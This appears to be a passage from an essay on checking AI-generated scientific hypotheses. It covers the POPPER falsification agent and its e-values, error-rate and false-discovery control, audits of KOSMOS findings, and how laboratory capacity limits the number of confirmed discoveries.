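Language-model agents can now do much of the first stage, which takes less work than follow-up. In *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe POPPER, a system that tests a hypothesis by trying to refute its consequences. One agent proposes something measurable that should hold if the hypothesis is true. A checker rejects proposals that aren't relevant enough, and a second agent writes and runs the analysis, which gives a p-value. The first agent sees only the names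 and descriptions of the data tables, so it can't choose a test based on the values in them.

POPPER turns each p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that stays valid when testing stops early, and multiplies the results together. The published numbers fit the formula

$$e = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

POPPER tested the hypothesis that the gene *ZAP70* regulates an immune signal called interleukin-2. The first test gave a p-value of 1, which lowered the evidence to 0.5. The second gave 0.0088, which raised it to 2.67. The third produced no result and, judging by the reported total, was counted as another p-value of 1. The fourth gave 0.00047, which brought the evidence to 30.8. POPPER accepted the hypothesis because an error level of 0.10 requires evidence of at least 10.

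On three collections of hypotheses, POPPER accepted 8% to 10% of the false ones and 58% to 64% of the true ones. Removing the relevance checker raised the error rate to 30% or more on the two biology collections. POPPER was about as accurate as nine computational biologists and worked 9.7 times faster. Its performance depended heavily on the language model, and with the small model Claude Haiku 3.5 it accepted 78% of the false hypotheses in one collection. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and today's are much stronger.

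Huang and colleagues made their false hypotheses by shuffling columns of data, which also removes any confounding. The 8% to 10% error rate therefore includes errors from chance and from the agents' mistakes, but not from confounding, such as a feature that tracks a hospital's scanner. The rate applies to one hypothesis at a time, so POPPER would accept about 80 to 100 of 1,000 false hypotheses. The researchers leave control of the false discovery rate to future work. The e-BH rule described earlier could control it, but POPPER would have to test for longer. With 200 candidates and a level of 0.10, each of 20 discoveries would need an e-value of 100 instead of 10.

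*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) describes software that gives an AI system an error budget for testing a long stream of hypotheses. Each test uses some of the budget, and each discovery restores part of it. The software sets the threshold for every test before the result arrives. In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, ordinary testing at 0.05 gave a false discovery rate of 41%. The budget kept the rate near 1%, well below the target of 5%, so the method probably misses some effects that it could find without exceeding the target. A separate component removes the validation data from the environment where the AI's code runs, though the released system doesn't yet use this component. *Cost-Aware Generalized α-Investing for Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Cook, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) extends this kind of budget to experiments that cost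 money.

Automated checks still need a suitable null hypothesis. Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, audited three hypotheses about radiation from an AI system called KOSMOS by comparing its chosen genes with random ones. They judged one hypothesis well supported, one uncertain and one false. Two of these verdicts seem too firm:

- The supported finding was that a gene called *CDO1* predicts how strongly breast cancer cells respond. Only 0.39% of random genes did as well. But in a search of 20,000 genes, about 78 would do so, and the audit used the same 16 cell lines that KOSMOS had analysed.
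- The rejected finding involved only four cell lines. Random orderings of four lines give a perfect correlation about 8% of the time, so no result could have reached significance at 0.05.

Agents can help find such problems too. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) reports that scientists working with auditing agents found 14 times as many valid errors as scientists who reviewed the work by hand.

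### When the laboratory is the bottleneck

A free check can lead to a higher cost per true finding than a good $500 replication. In the two-stage example, a free check that performed as POPPER did on the interleukin-2 hypotheses (58% power and 8% false positives) would send about 12 true and 15 false candidates to the laboratory, at about $45,000 per true finding. That is far below $200,000 but above the $37,500 with the replication.

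Using both checks would lower the cost per finding to about $23,000 if their errors were independent, but only nine of the 20 true candidates would pass both. If each finding is worth more than about $58,000, the replication alone gives a larger total gain, so a laboratory that minimises only the cost per finding will filter too much.

Computation also can't replace experiments that a laboratory has no capacity to run. Suppose the laboratory can run 25 tests a year, and each computational check has 80% power and a 5% false positive rate. The table again assumes independent errors.

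| Candidates a year | Share true | Checks | True and false candidates that pass | True findings confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% | 1 | 16 and 9 | 16 |
| 2,000 | 10% | 1 | 160 and 90 | 16 |
| 2,000 | 10% | 2 | 128 and 5 | 24 |
| 2,000 | 1% | 1 | 16 and 99 | 3 or 4 |
| 2,000 | 1% | 2 | 13 and 5 | 13 |

Generating ten times as many candidates does not by itself produce more findings. A second check helps, but the number of findings can never exceed 25. If most of the additional candidates are poor, the laboratory can end up with fewer findings than before.

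*When quality beats quantity* similarly concludes that, in drug discovery, raising the correlation between a screening model and clinical outcomes by 0.1 can matter as much as screening 10 or even 100 times as many compounds. For feature screens, this suggests using computation for checks that can expose a confounder, such as testing the features on data from other hospitals, instead of for more tests of the same data.

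*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biomedicine with mathematics, where checking a candidate solution takes almost no effort and generating huge numbers of them has worked well. Each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Automated laboratories may narrow the gap, and *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes some that already run around the clock. If they cut the cost of a test from $20,000 to $2,000, a candidate with a 90% chance of being false would be worth testing whenever a true finding was worth more than $20,000, instead of $200,000.
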